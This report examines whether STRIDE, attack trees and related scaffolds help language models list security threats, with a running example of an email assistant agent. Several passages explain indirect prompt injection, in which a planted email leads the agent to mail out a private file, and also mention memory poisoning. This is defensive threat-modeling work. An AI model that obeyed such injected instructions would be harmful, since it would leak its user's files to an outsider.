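# Do STRIDE and attack trees help language models find threats to AI systems?

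## How STRIDE and attack trees list threats

Threat modeling means examining a system's design to list what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. Two of its best-known methods, STRIDE and attack trees, were published in 1999. STRIDE sorts threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it into the steps that would achieve it. Developers now write both methods into prompts for large language models, or use them to check what the models produce. This report uses *scaffold* to mean any structure that guides or checks a model's search in this way, whether it is a list of categories, a loop over the parts of a system or a tree. A scaffold might make a model's list of threats more complete and more repeatable. It might also cause the model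 to miss attacks that nobody had thought of in 1999, which include many attacks on AI systems.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack, who then ran threat modeling at the company, noted that people use "threat" for both the person attacking and the thing that might go wrong. The second sense is the useful one for STRIDE. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which introduced STRIDE, distinguishes threats from vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is a possible event with a bad effect on the system, a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, and an attack is what somebody does to exploit that weakness. For example, if an eavesdropper can record a bank debit and send it again, the repeated debit is the threat and the missing check on message order is the vulnerability.

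### Drawing the system

An analyst needs a description of the system before looking for threats to it. With STRIDE this is usually a data flow diagram (DFD), which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and outside services that deal with the system), processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), and data flows (arrows showing how information moves). Security engineers add dotted lines for trust boundaries, where the level of privilege changes. Shostack says Microsoft chose this notation because it is easy to understand and because a great many attacks follow the flow of data. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

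Much of the later analysis depends on the diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for Microsoft's developers by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives rules of thumb for drawing a sound one. Data must come from somewhere and go somewhere, so every store needs a reader and a writer. Data also cannot move directly from a person to a disk, so a process has to carry it. The article's own first diagram of a sales-reporting system broke the first rule because it showed a database that received data but had no reader.

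Take a mail assistant built on a language model. The user types a request, such as a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant reads the inbox and a store of private files and can send mail. That makes it an *agent*, a language model that plans and acts through tools such as search, email or code execution. Its diagram has eleven elements:

- two external entities: the user, and an outsider who exchanges mail with the user;
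- one process: the assistant;
- two data stores: the inbox and the file store;
- six data flows: requests from the user to the assistant, answers from the assistant to the user, mail from the outsider to the inbox, messages from the inbox to the assistant, files from the file store to the assistant, and mail from the assistant to the outsider.

A trust boundary separates the outsider from everything else. Only two flows, the incoming and outgoing mail, cross it. The flow from the inbox to the assistant stays inside the boundary but carries text that the outsider wrote. That text could contain a *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is *indirect* when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a message or a web page. A language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, so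 the assistant may obey a sentence in an email that tells it to forward the budget file.

Hernan and colleagues wrote that a strict theorist would ignore data flows that stay inside a trust boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. As a compromise, they suggested examining these flows but spending more effort on exposed ones. In the mail assistant, an analyst who followed this advice would spend less effort on the flow that delivers the injected text to the model. The analyst could redraw the boundary to run between the inbox and the assistant, but would probably do so only after hearing of prompt injection.

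### The six categories

Kohnfelder and Garg wrote their paper for an internal Microsoft journal, and it did not become public for more than a decade. Dark Reading's *20 Years of STRIDE* credits the paper as the first to structure the process of finding threats, at a time when experts mostly published their conclusions. The paper gave product teams six headings, with examples under each, to go through at the design stage. It contained no data flow diagrams.

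*STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each heading with the security property that the threat violates. The meanings below follow that chart, and the last column gives an invented example for the mail assistant.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | The outsider writes under a colleague's address |
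| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone alters a stored file before the assistant summarizes it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | The user denies having ordered a message, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone without permission to see it | A private file reaches the outsider |
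| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | A flood of very long messages ties up the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without authorization | The outsider gets the assistant to act as only the user may order it to |

The categories overlap, as Kohnfelder and Garg pointed out. An intruder who tampers with a log can then repudiate what it recorded, and one who gains an administrator's privileges can tamper with almost anything. In Hernan and colleagues' sales system, an attacker could delete a salesperson from a list and so stop that person from registering sales. This could count as denial of service, but they classed it as tampering and told readers not to worry about the terminology. Analysts similarly disagree about which category prompt injection belongs in. The ambiguity does little harm when someone is looking for threats,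 since any category that brings the threat to mind is good enough. It becomes a real problem when a researcher grades a language model on choosing the "right" category.

Some harms fit none of STRIDE's six categories. The 1999 paper ended with a list of them, including rogue administrators and "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted source violates its user's privacy, for example by sending personal data to the vendor. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter from a textbook that one of STRIDE's originators co-wrote, adds a medical device whose faulty configuration injures the patient. STRIDE has no letter for physical harm, and the chapter half-seriously proposes a seventh letter, D for "damage" or "danger".

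### From categories to cells

At first, Microsoft's teams looked for threats by brainstorming over a diagram in a meeting. According to Shostack's 2008 paper, this had problems of completeness and repeatability even when experts did it, and most of Microsoft's engineers were not experts. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard then went through records of published vulnerabilities and of problems reported to Microsoft, and found that certain kinds of threat turn up at certain kinds of element. This led to *STRIDE-per-element*, in which the analyst visits each element of the diagram and considers only those of the six STRIDE categories that are marked for its type.

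| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | x | | x | | | | 2 elements × 2 = 4 |
| Process | x | x | x | x | x | x | 1 element × 6 = 6 |
| Data store | | x | | x | x | | 2 elements × 3 = 6 |
| Data flow | | x | | x | x | | 6 elements × 3 = 18 |
| Total | | | | | | | 34 cells |

Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains some of the blanks. A data store only holds data and runs at no privilege level, so nobody can elevate privileges through it. An external entity may be a person. An attacker can impersonate a person, and a person can deny having done something, but tampering with a person makes little sense.

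So the analyst has 34 cells to examine for the mail assistant. That count depends partly on which version of the table is used, and more on how the diagram is drawn. The 2007 post also marks repudiation for data stores, because attackers go after logs to hide what they did, and this would raise the count to 36. Shostack's version has the extra mark only for stores that are logs. By the rules of Hernan and colleagues, the diagram should also show a mail server between the outsider and the inbox, since something has to write the incoming mail to disk. Adding it means one more process and one more flow, which makes 43 cells for the same product. The cells are also oddly distributed, with 18 of the original 34 on data flows and six on the process that contains the language model, the one unusual part of the system.

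A marked cell also does not describe a specific threat. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, compares two outputs for the spoofing cell of a user. A traditional tool prints that the user can be spoofed. A tool built on a language model describes an attacker who uses a good photograph or video of the user to get past facial recognition. The chart supplies the same general statement for every system, and whoever fills in the cell must add the details. One cell can hold several threats or none worth recording.

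In the 2008 paper, Shostack wrote that the chart concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. He made "no claim of universal applicability" and said other organizations might extend or replace it. When a developer pastes the chart into a prompt about a language-model agent, its marks and blanks still reflect Microsoft's experience with the software of that period.

In *STRIDE-per-interaction*, the analyst goes through the diagram one interaction at a time and uses a larger table to see which categories apply. Each interaction consists of a source, a flow and a destination. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, illustrate the method with a home-monitoring system in which a sensor sends readings to a gateway. The gateway keeps no log, so it can later deny having received them. An analyst who looks at the sensor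 and the gateway separately can easily miss this threat because it arises from the exchange between them.

Sion, Wuyts and colleagues made the fullest case for listing threats by interaction in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, though they considered privacy threats and relied on argument and example. An element that takes part in several interactions can face a different threat in each. A social network's database may return too much about the people in it, and the queries sent to it may reveal who is asking. An analyst who considers the database only once may stop after finding the first threat. Going element by element also produces duplicates, because the same problem shows up at the source, on the flow and at the destination. However, the element chart is small and simple, and Mbaka and Tuma quote Shostack's 2014 textbook, which describes the interaction variant as "too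 complex to use without a reference chart handy". This complexity matters less for a language model, which can keep the whole table in its prompt.

The mail assistant system has six interactions, one for each flow, and the assistant itself takes part in five. An analyst who applies STRIDE per element considers tampering with the assistant once. An analyst who applies it per interaction considers the assistant when it receives requests from the user, and again when it receives messages from the inbox, where an injected instruction would come in.

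### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) works in the other direction, from the attacker's goal back to the means. The goal is the root of the tree. The ways of achieving it are the branches below, and each branch can be divided further in the same way. Schneier's first example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so they are OR branches. Steps that must all succeed are AND branches. For example, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

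The analyst assigns values to the tree's lowest nodes, the leaves, and uses them to work out the values of the nodes above. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the sum of its children's costs. For Schneier's safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack would cost $60,000, presumably for hired thugs.

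A node can also hold a probability. Schneier listed probability alongside cost and time in a December 1996 patent application. The 1999 article mentions it without giving a formula, but one follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Here is a small tree for the mail assistant, with invented numbers.

Goal: an outsider obtains a private file (OR)

1. By indirect prompt injection (AND)
   - The assistant reads a message containing the outsider's hidden instructions: 0.8
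   - The assistant follows them and opens the file: 0.5
   - The assistant mails the file to the outsider and nothing stops it: 0.3
2. By stealing the user's password and opening the file store directly: 0.05

The injection succeeds only if all three steps do, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. Each number is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have, so the steps need not be independent. At the root, the outsider fails only if both branches fail. If the branches are independent, the outsider's chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16. If they are not, it could range from 0.12, if the password theft works only when the injection does too, to 0.17, if the two never succeed together.

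The tree also shows how much a defense would reduce the risk. Suppose the user has to approve every outgoing attachment, which cuts the probability of the injection's last step from 0.3 to 0.03. The branch falls to 0.012 and the root to about 0.06, most of which now comes from the stolen password. Schneier made a similar point with PGP, a program for encrypting email. His tree showed that recording someone's keystrokes was far easier than breaking the cipher at either key length under discussion, though people worried about the length of the keys.

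This works only if the tree includes the relevant branches. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would draw only the password branch and report 0.05 without making any arithmetic error. Schneier recommended giving the tree to someone else to add what they could think of, and repeating this, possibly over several months. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of the textbook *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, recommends rechecking each node for another way it could happen, with STRIDE or a library of known attacks as a check. The chapter also warns that making new trees for general use is hard even for security experts.

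The two methods therefore combine easily. STRIDE covers the diagram part by part but leaves each finding in its own cell, while a tree shows how steps at the inbox, the assistant and the outgoing mail together let an attacker steal a file. Microsoft combined them by preparing a tree in advance for each marked pairing of category and element type, with general attacks as the leaves. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes the resulting catalog of 12 trees as a checklist for filling in the cells. In the sales system of Hernan and colleagues, the tree for tampering with a data flow prompted the question of whether anything prevented replays. Until then, nobody had considered that a salesperson competing for a holiday could submit the same sales twice.

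### Catalogs of known attacks

People who fill in a cell or a leaf need to know some attacks, which they can find in three public catalogs. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, which covers attacks on conventional systems. It lists techniques, such as phishing, and groups them by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in or carrying data out. MITRE ATLAS uses the same layout for attacks on AI systems, including training data poisoning and prompt injection. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a shorter list from a volunteer software security community, describes ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", meaning that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. Tool builders attach such catalogs to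 attack trees. For example, *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Amazon Web Services that matches each leaf to techniques in ATT&CK or a similar catalog.

### Scoring a list of threats

Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Most researchers since then have compared the threats found with a *reference list*, the threats or known vulnerabilities that experts have agreed on for the same system. Suppose the reference list for the mail assistant has 20 threats, and a language model reports 12, of which 8 are on the list and 4 are wrong.

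*Threat coverage*, or recall, is the share of the reference threats that the model found, here 8 out of 20, or 0.40. *Precision* is the share of reported threats that are correct and relevant to the system. Mbaka and Tuma write it as TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives, which gives 8 out of 12, or 0.67. A longer list usually raises coverage but lowers precision, because it includes more real threats and more incorrect or irrelevant ones. Errors in the reference list also affect both measures. If one of the four threats counted as wrong is real but the experts overlooked it, the model's precision score will be too low unless somebody judges the extra items one by one.

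*Category coverage* is the share of a taxonomy's categories for which the list includes at least one threat. If the model's eight correct threats include at least one for each letter of STRIDE, category coverage is 100 percent, even though the model missed twelve of the twenty threats. A prompt that tells the model to go through the six letters will raise category coverage almost automatically, so a higher score is weak evidence that the scaffold finds more threats. Readers can easily mistake category coverage for threat coverage when a paper reports only "coverage".

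*Reproducibility* is the degree to which repeated runs or different analysts list the same threats for the same system. One measure divides the number of threats two lists share by the number of distinct threats across both. If two runs list ten threats each and share six, they have 14 distinct threats between them and an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. Someone must first decide whether differently worded threats are the same, and a lenient judge can raise the score considerably. A model can also score 1 even if it misses the same threats on every run.

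## How the methods are built into language-model tools

Tool builders now use language models to turn a marked STRIDE cell into a threat to a particular system. One commercial example is an agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), that reads design documents or source code and lists threats under STRIDE. It entered public preview in June. Builders add structure to such tools at five points, each with its own typical side effects.

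| Use of the scaffold | Failure it should reduce | Failure it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the categories in one prompt | Forgotten categories | Attention held inside the given categories |
| Looping over every element and category | Skipped components | Filler to complete a cell; duplicates |
| Retrieving entries from threat catalogs | Missing knowledge | Attention held to the catalog; labels that fit badly |
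| Expanding each threat into a tree | Shallow attack paths | Invented steps; the same steps in many trees |
| Checking a finished list for gaps | Categories left empty | Filler to close the gap |

### STRIDE GPT

Matthew Adams, head of security enablement at the bank Citi, built the open-source tool STRIDE GPT soon after ChatGPT came out. He wanted developers with no security training to be able to use it. As he explained on the podcast SE Radio in December 2024, the user either describes the application in text or provides a diagram or a link to a code repository, from which a language model writes the description in a separate call. The user then adds a few facts, such as the type of application and how people log in. The tool combines all this with a request for STRIDE threats, and the model typically returns two or three per category. Further calls produce attack trees, risk scores, countermeasures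 and test cases.

In that design, the security knowledge comes from the model. *Auspex* (2025), a paper on another tool, describes STRIDE GPT's prompts as short statements of the expert role and the task. Auspex's prompts include detailed guidance on how practitioners do threat modeling, an approach its developers call "tradecraft prompting".

Two or three threats for each of the six STRIDE categories makes 12 to 18, however large the system is. The mail assistant has 34 cells, so if each threat belongs to one cell, at least 16 cells have no threats listed. Few real systems suit a similar quota for every category. The model may invent a second repudiation threat to fill the quota while leaving out a fourth way to hijack the assistant.

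### Looping over the parts

Tool builders can stop a model from skipping components by asking about them one at a time. In *Leveraging LLMs for Threat Modeling*, the pseudonymous developer xvnpw tried this with GPT-3.5 after a simple instruction produced nothing meaningful. The developer first asked the model for the architecture's data flows, then used a second prompt to ask for STRIDE threats to each flow in turn.

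The first prompt also limited the list to internal components and excluded people. Applied literally to the mail assistant, it would keep only two of the six flows, those from the inbox and the file store. The loop would then cover the message with the injected instructions but not the outgoing mail that contains the stolen file.

STRIDE GPT had a similar problem after Adams added a mode that analyzes source code. In this mode, a planner divides the code into subsystems, an agent explores each one, and a final pass looks for threats that cut across them. The planner worked from a sample of files taken in alphabetical order, and a single large directory could fill the sample. On crAPI, a deliberately vulnerable test application from OWASP, the plan left out two of the six services, but the tool still reported a complete run. Version 0.20, released in 2026, samples from the whole directory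 tree.

xvnpw's later tool, AI Security Analyzer, uses the per-element method without a real loop. Its prompt gives the model the role of an expert and tells it to "provide a threat model using STRIDE per element methodology". The prompt then lists the sections to write, starting with assets and trust boundaries. All of this goes to the model at once, so the model has to keep track of which elements it has covered. An optional refinement mode feeds the draft back for another pass.

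xvnpw (2025), in *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, ran this prompt without refinement on Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The test system was a fictional and deliberately underspecified nutrition application that sends dietitians' text to ChatGPT. The post discusses nine of the model's threats, including prompt injection, a stolen access key and a flood of requests that runs up the ChatGPT bill. xvnpw accepted all nine, had doubts about the trust boundaries, and called the result the most impressive threat model so far. However, one person judged one model's output, and there was no plain prompt for comparison. Gemini may also have trained on xvnpw's earlier threat models, which were in a public repository. Even after this success, xvnpw thought that splitting the job into small prompts was the more promising approach.

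Real loops have drawbacks, though. Two or three threats for each of the mail assistant's 34 cells would make a list of 68 to 102, many of them duplicates of the same injection. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, counts this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a study of a test system for power-grid sensors, in which STRIDE worked well on individual components but could miss threats between them.

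### Catalogs, trees and checks

Version 0.15 of STRIDE GPT added knowledge from outside the model. If a user selects "Generative AI application", the analysis includes the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Selecting "Agentic AI application" adds a second OWASP list, written for agents. The tool also checks the description for common designs and adds threats specific to each, such as an attacker planting false memories in an agent with persistent memory. Adams mapped every risk on the agent list to one of the six STRIDE categories, so the output is still organized by those categories. Other projects have focused on AI applications from the start. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) proposes a tool for applications that contain a language model, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on agents.

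The OWASP lists make it harder to tell what STRIDE contributes. If the current version finds prompt injection in the mail assistant, that is most likely because prompt injection is on OWASP's list. The Gemini test suggests that a recent model may also identify it without such a list.

In version 0.16 the OWASP lists became reference cards, which the agent can load when it considers them relevant. Version 0.17 added cards for MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, so that a threat can carry the identifier of a known technique. A script builds these cards from MITRE's files, and the cards include an instruction to use only the identifiers listed there, because models otherwise make some up. A model can find more threats if it reads a catalog before listing them, but labels added afterwards only help people look up and compare the threats already listed.

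At this step, *AegisShield* (2025) uses a catalog only to label threats. Its prompt contains a finished threat scenario, 25 ATT&CK techniques, and an instruction to choose the most relevant one. A model that follows this instruction will label every threat, even if none of the 25 techniques describes it well.

Attack trees break threats already on the list into steps. STRIDE GPT has drawn them since version 0.2, and Leo and colleagues' system also expands threats into trees. In the mail assistant, a threat listed only as "a private file reaches the outsider" would gain the steps leading to that outcome. But the trees for threats in the spoofing, disclosure and elevation cells could all contain the same malicious message, and a goal that nobody listed gets no tree.

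AWS's Threat Designer, from 2025, checks its own output. HKU SPACE's *Accelerate threat modeling with generative AI*, a repost of an article by AWS staff, describes how the tool identifies assets, then data flows and trust boundaries, and then threats. The user can set the number of passes, up to 15. Otherwise, a gap-analysis step looks for missed threats and triggers further passes until it rates the list as comprehensive enough. Further passes may catch a threat that the model could have identified the first time but left out, though they are less likely to catch an attack that it has no information about.

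Threat Composer, another AWS tool, has a simpler check and no generative model. Its dashboard flags gaps in category coverage, according to cybersecai's *AI-Powered Threat Modeling for Secure System Design*, but one weak threat would be enough to fill an empty category. PILLAR, a privacy tool, checks for irrelevant threats instead of missing categories. According to *Auspex*, an agent decides whether each threat in a set of possible threats applies to the system, which should remove filler.

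### One prompt for three frameworks

Jeršič, Turkanović and Beranič (2025), in *Towards a Sustainable Cybersecurity Governance*, examined whether one general prompt could serve STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN. Such a prompt might make all of this work on prompts unnecessary. PASTA is a seven-stage process that starts from an organization's business objectives, and LINDDUN is a set of seven categories of privacy threat modeled on STRIDE. They concluded that a universal guideline is feasible for broad applications but needs adapting to be effective, because privacy, regulatory and changing risks require different treatment.

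Two of the three frameworks, STRIDE and LINDDUN, conflict over non-repudiation. STRIDE treats it as a property to protect, while LINDDUN lists it as a threat because people sometimes need to be able to deny what they did. A log proving that the user ordered a message to be sent would therefore be a safeguard under STRIDE but a threat under LINDDUN, so a prompt that uses both has to tell the model which view to take. Even with a prompt that handled all three frameworks well, a model might find no more threats than it would if the prompt named no framework.

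### Shostack's objections and the builders' replies

In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, a 2025 post on his Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack doubts that chatbots will do threat modeling well anytime soon. He questions their accuracy, but he worries more about how people respond to the output. It is confident and dull, so it persuades and bores readers, many of whom lack the skill to judge it. Small accidental changes in a prompt can also alter the answer drastically. Good benchmark scores may not show that a model can do threat modeling well, because it can pass a test written for people and still misunderstand the concepts in ways no person would.

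*Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI* reports that a student in a training course gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some participants got more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun* adds that no one wanted to stop producing output and start evaluating it.

In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* (May 2026), Shostack criticized a chatbot's threat model for a small web application. Its list of "assets at risk" mixed things worth stealing, such as the user database, with methods of attack and their consequences. He thought it was just credible enough to convince a non-expert, and hard for a team to act on.

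Most of these examples involve chatbots with little or no scaffold. The prompt in the Claude case requested a threat model without naming a method, and Shostack tells the student's story as a warning against asking ChatGPT for a whole threat model at once. If anything, they are arguments for more structure. Shostack accepts part of this. *Threat Modeling Tools* distinguishes six levels of use, from an ordinary chatbot to continuing product development, and he expects a tuned and tested set of prompts to do far better than casual chatting. He also thinks a model might beat untrained people, or no threat modeling at all. His doubt is whether even a dramatic improvement would be sufficient. (He sells courses on the subject and advises IriusRisk, which makes threat modeling software.)

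Shostack also argues in *How could LLMs change threat modeling* that, however good the list is, much of the value comes from people doing the work, because they find better designs along the way. A team that argued about whether the mail assistant should trust its inbox might redraw the boundary and change the product, but it might not get that far if it received the same threat in a 50-page report.

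Adams had answered some of these points in the SE Radio interview the year before. He said that people are also inconsistent and miss things on a bad day, and that some teams had given STRIDE GPT a fairly simple description and found valid threats missing from their earlier threat models. He estimated that a decent threat model of a business system takes 20 to 25 hours, and that the tool saves at least 75 percent of that time, even with about half a day for checking. He acknowledged that the model's output may not reflect how much risk an organization will accept. For the interviewer's hobby project, for instance, the tool had recommended multi-factor login, which seemed excessive. These are Adams's impressions of a tool he built, and they provide little evidence about STRIDE itself because any second review might also have found the missing threats.

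The newest version of STRIDE GPT partly answers the objection about accuracy. When it analyzes source code, the agent must quote the code behind each threat, and the program checks each quotation against the file and marks any it cannot find as unverified. A match proves that the code exists, but someone still has to decide whether the threat is real. xvnpw's view is closer to Shostack's. In the post, xvnpw recommends language models for learning and first drafts but remains skeptical of full automation, partly because teams never write down much of what a threat modeler needs to know.

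### Isolating the effect of the structure

Neither side's evidence separates the scaffold from everything else in the tool. To do that, an experimenter would give the same model the same system description and the same token budget, with and without the structure. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

The first two conditions are easy to break by accident. If the structured version gets a data flow diagram and the plain version gets only a paragraph of text, any difference in their results may come from the diagram. STRIDE GPT can also use a stronger model for planning than for the rest of the work, so a fair test would need that option switched off.

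The token budget matters most for loops. If the description of the mail assistant takes 2,000 tokens and the answer for each cell takes 300, a loop over 34 cells uses 34 × 2,300 = 78,200 tokens. A single plain request with a 3,000-token answer uses 5,000. Within the loop's token budget, the experimenter could run the plain request 15 times and merge the lists. Since the student's runs varied between 20 and 44 threats, merging would probably add threats even without STRIDE. Hidden reasoning also counts toward the budget, and slides from AWS (2025) list reasoning settings of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for Threat Designer. STRIDE GPT now records tokens for each phase and subsystem where the model's provider reports them, which would make it practical to match budgets.

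Two further versions would show which part of a scaffold matters. One would loop over the elements and ask what could go wrong at each, without naming any categories. The other would name the six categories in a single prompt. The experimenter should run every version several times and have judges score threat coverage and precision without knowing which version produced which list. The experts who write the reference list should not use STRIDE. If they did, the structured versions would get credit for looking in the same places as the experts.

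## Controlled experiments with human analysts

It is unclear how much STRIDE and attack trees help people find threats, though that help is the natural reason to expect them to help language models. Researchers have counted the threats that people find with STRIDE and compared one structured method with another, usually with students. But no published experiment seems to have compared a structured method with plain brainstorming, which would be needed to show that structure helps.

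### How many threats students find with STRIDE

In 2015, Scandariato and colleagues published the first measurements of STRIDE's results. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science used STRIDE on a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. They worked in teams of about four and had three lectures of training, about 50 pages of documentation, and Microsoft's catalog of threat trees as a checklist. Each team started in a four-hour lab and finished at home. In the third year, the teams analyzed a version of the system with login and access controls, and drew much larger diagrams.

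| | Years 1 and 2 (10 teams) | Year 3 (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Average elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Threat coverage | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Correct threats per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The hourly rates leave out the time spent writing the threats up. Including it halves the first figure to 0.9.

Most of what the students reported was correct, but they missed almost two thirds of the threats on the reference list. Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats.

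The researchers checked whether teams kept missing the same threats and found that they did not. They had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. The tree for denial of service alone had as many as 20 leaves, and a full pass over every element would have produced 214 threats for the average diagram in the first two years. The instructors therefore let teams describe each kind of threat once instead of repeating it for every element. The students rated the method's steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

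The reference list contained only the leaves in Microsoft's trees that applied to the system, so the coverage figure of 0.36 is the share of STRIDE's own checklist that the students identified. A real threat that matched no leaf would have counted as an error. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the students would have found more or fewer threats without STRIDE. The researchers called it a descriptive study for that reason.

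### Element by element or interaction by interaction

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) randomly assigned 110 master's students, in 27 teams, to one of the two main STRIDE variants, STRIDE-per-element or STRIDE-per-interaction. Each team drew and analyzed a diagram of the home-monitoring system in a four-hour lab. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment in 2022 with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, in a two-hour class.

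| | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | 0.62 | 0.49 | not measured | not measured |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per team-hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

In the original experiment, only the gap in coverage was statistically significant (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time). Even that is not very strong evidence, because the experimenters tested three measures, and the usual correction for three tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. They also suggested that the materials might explain the gap. The textbook chapter has more examples for the element variant, and its chart for the interaction variant is harder to use.

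The replication cannot answer this question because Mbaka and Tuma did not count overlooked threats. They again found no significant difference in precision or in threats per hour, though this time the interaction teams did slightly better on both. They also could not show that the variants are equally good, which they had defined in advance as differing by less than 0.5 threats per hour and 5 percentage points of precision. The data were too noisy because they came from 22 teams of very uneven quality, one of which reported 63 incorrect threats.

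In both experiments, the students identified fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats in the other four categories. Mbaka and Tuma suspect that students do not understand how an attacker would carry out such threats. The STRIDE-per-element chart may also contribute, since it marks elevation of privilege only for processes.

Tuma's doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021), reprints the original experiment and also reports that about 30 percent of the students' threats were duplicates. Some came from what Tuma calls threat fabrication, in which a team wrote down a threat mainly to complete the table of categories. A language model prompted for each cell in turn might produce the same filler. Both groups found the work long and tedious.

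The teams were also more likely to be right about data flows that cross a trust boundary. In the mail assistant, the flow that delivers the injected text does not cross one.

A later study found a clearer difference, but it too compared two structured methods. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant designed to find the most important threats sooner. In two industrial case studies, participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE. The order in which analysts work may therefore affect which threats they find without changing the total, so a count of threats would not show the difference.

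### Attack trees and misuse cases

Experiments on attack trees usually compare them with misuse cases, which describe how somebody could abuse one of a system's functions. To write misuse cases, the analyst starts from a diagram of what users do with the system and considers how each function could cause harm. Opdahl and Sindre compared the two methods in a pair of experiments with 63 students, published in 2009. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees and liked both methods about equally. Opdahl and Sindre had developed a standard template for misuse cases, so the difference in threats found did not favor their own method.

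However, Scandariato and colleagues point out that nobody checked whether the threats found in those experiments were correct or relevant. An attack tree leads the analyst to split each goal into smaller steps, which could lengthen the list of threats without covering more of the system. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) cites this work as showing that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases, but a longer list of unchecked threats isn't enough to show that.

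Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, ran a similar experiment with practitioners at their workplace. They reported that the practitioners, like the students, tended to find more threats with attack trees. But the difference was not statistically significant, according to the summary by Mbaka and Tuma (2024) in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. Karpati, Redda and colleagues also reported a new result, that misuse cases encouraged people to think of threats from earlier stages of development. Attack trees may well help people list more threats, but whether they improve the quality of those lists is an open question.

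### The missing brainstorming group

Misuse cases are the least structured method in these experiments, because they give the analyst no checklist of threats. But they still involve a diagram and a procedure, and attack trees also rely on brainstorming. To test the value of structure, an experiment would need a group that had the same documentation and time but was only asked what could go wrong. Scandariato and colleagues and Mbaka and Tuma both review earlier research, and neither review includes such an experiment.

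Other experiments also compare structured methods with each other. Meland and colleagues gave seven professionals one of two libraries of reusable threat models and saw no difference in the number or type of threats found. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared a method borrowed from safety engineering with misuse cases, using experts and students as participants. If two methods perform equally in such a study, the result doesn't show whether either is useful.

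An observation from the third year of the newspaper study comes closest to a before-and-after test. Before using STRIDE, the four teams wrote security requirements. The assignment explicitly included login and access control, but all four teams assumed that some form of login existed and did not say how the system would establish who a customer was. Their access rules did not cover deleting information. After the STRIDE analysis, they required hard-to-guess passwords sent over encrypted channels, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how a customer could tell that the newspaper's site was genuine.

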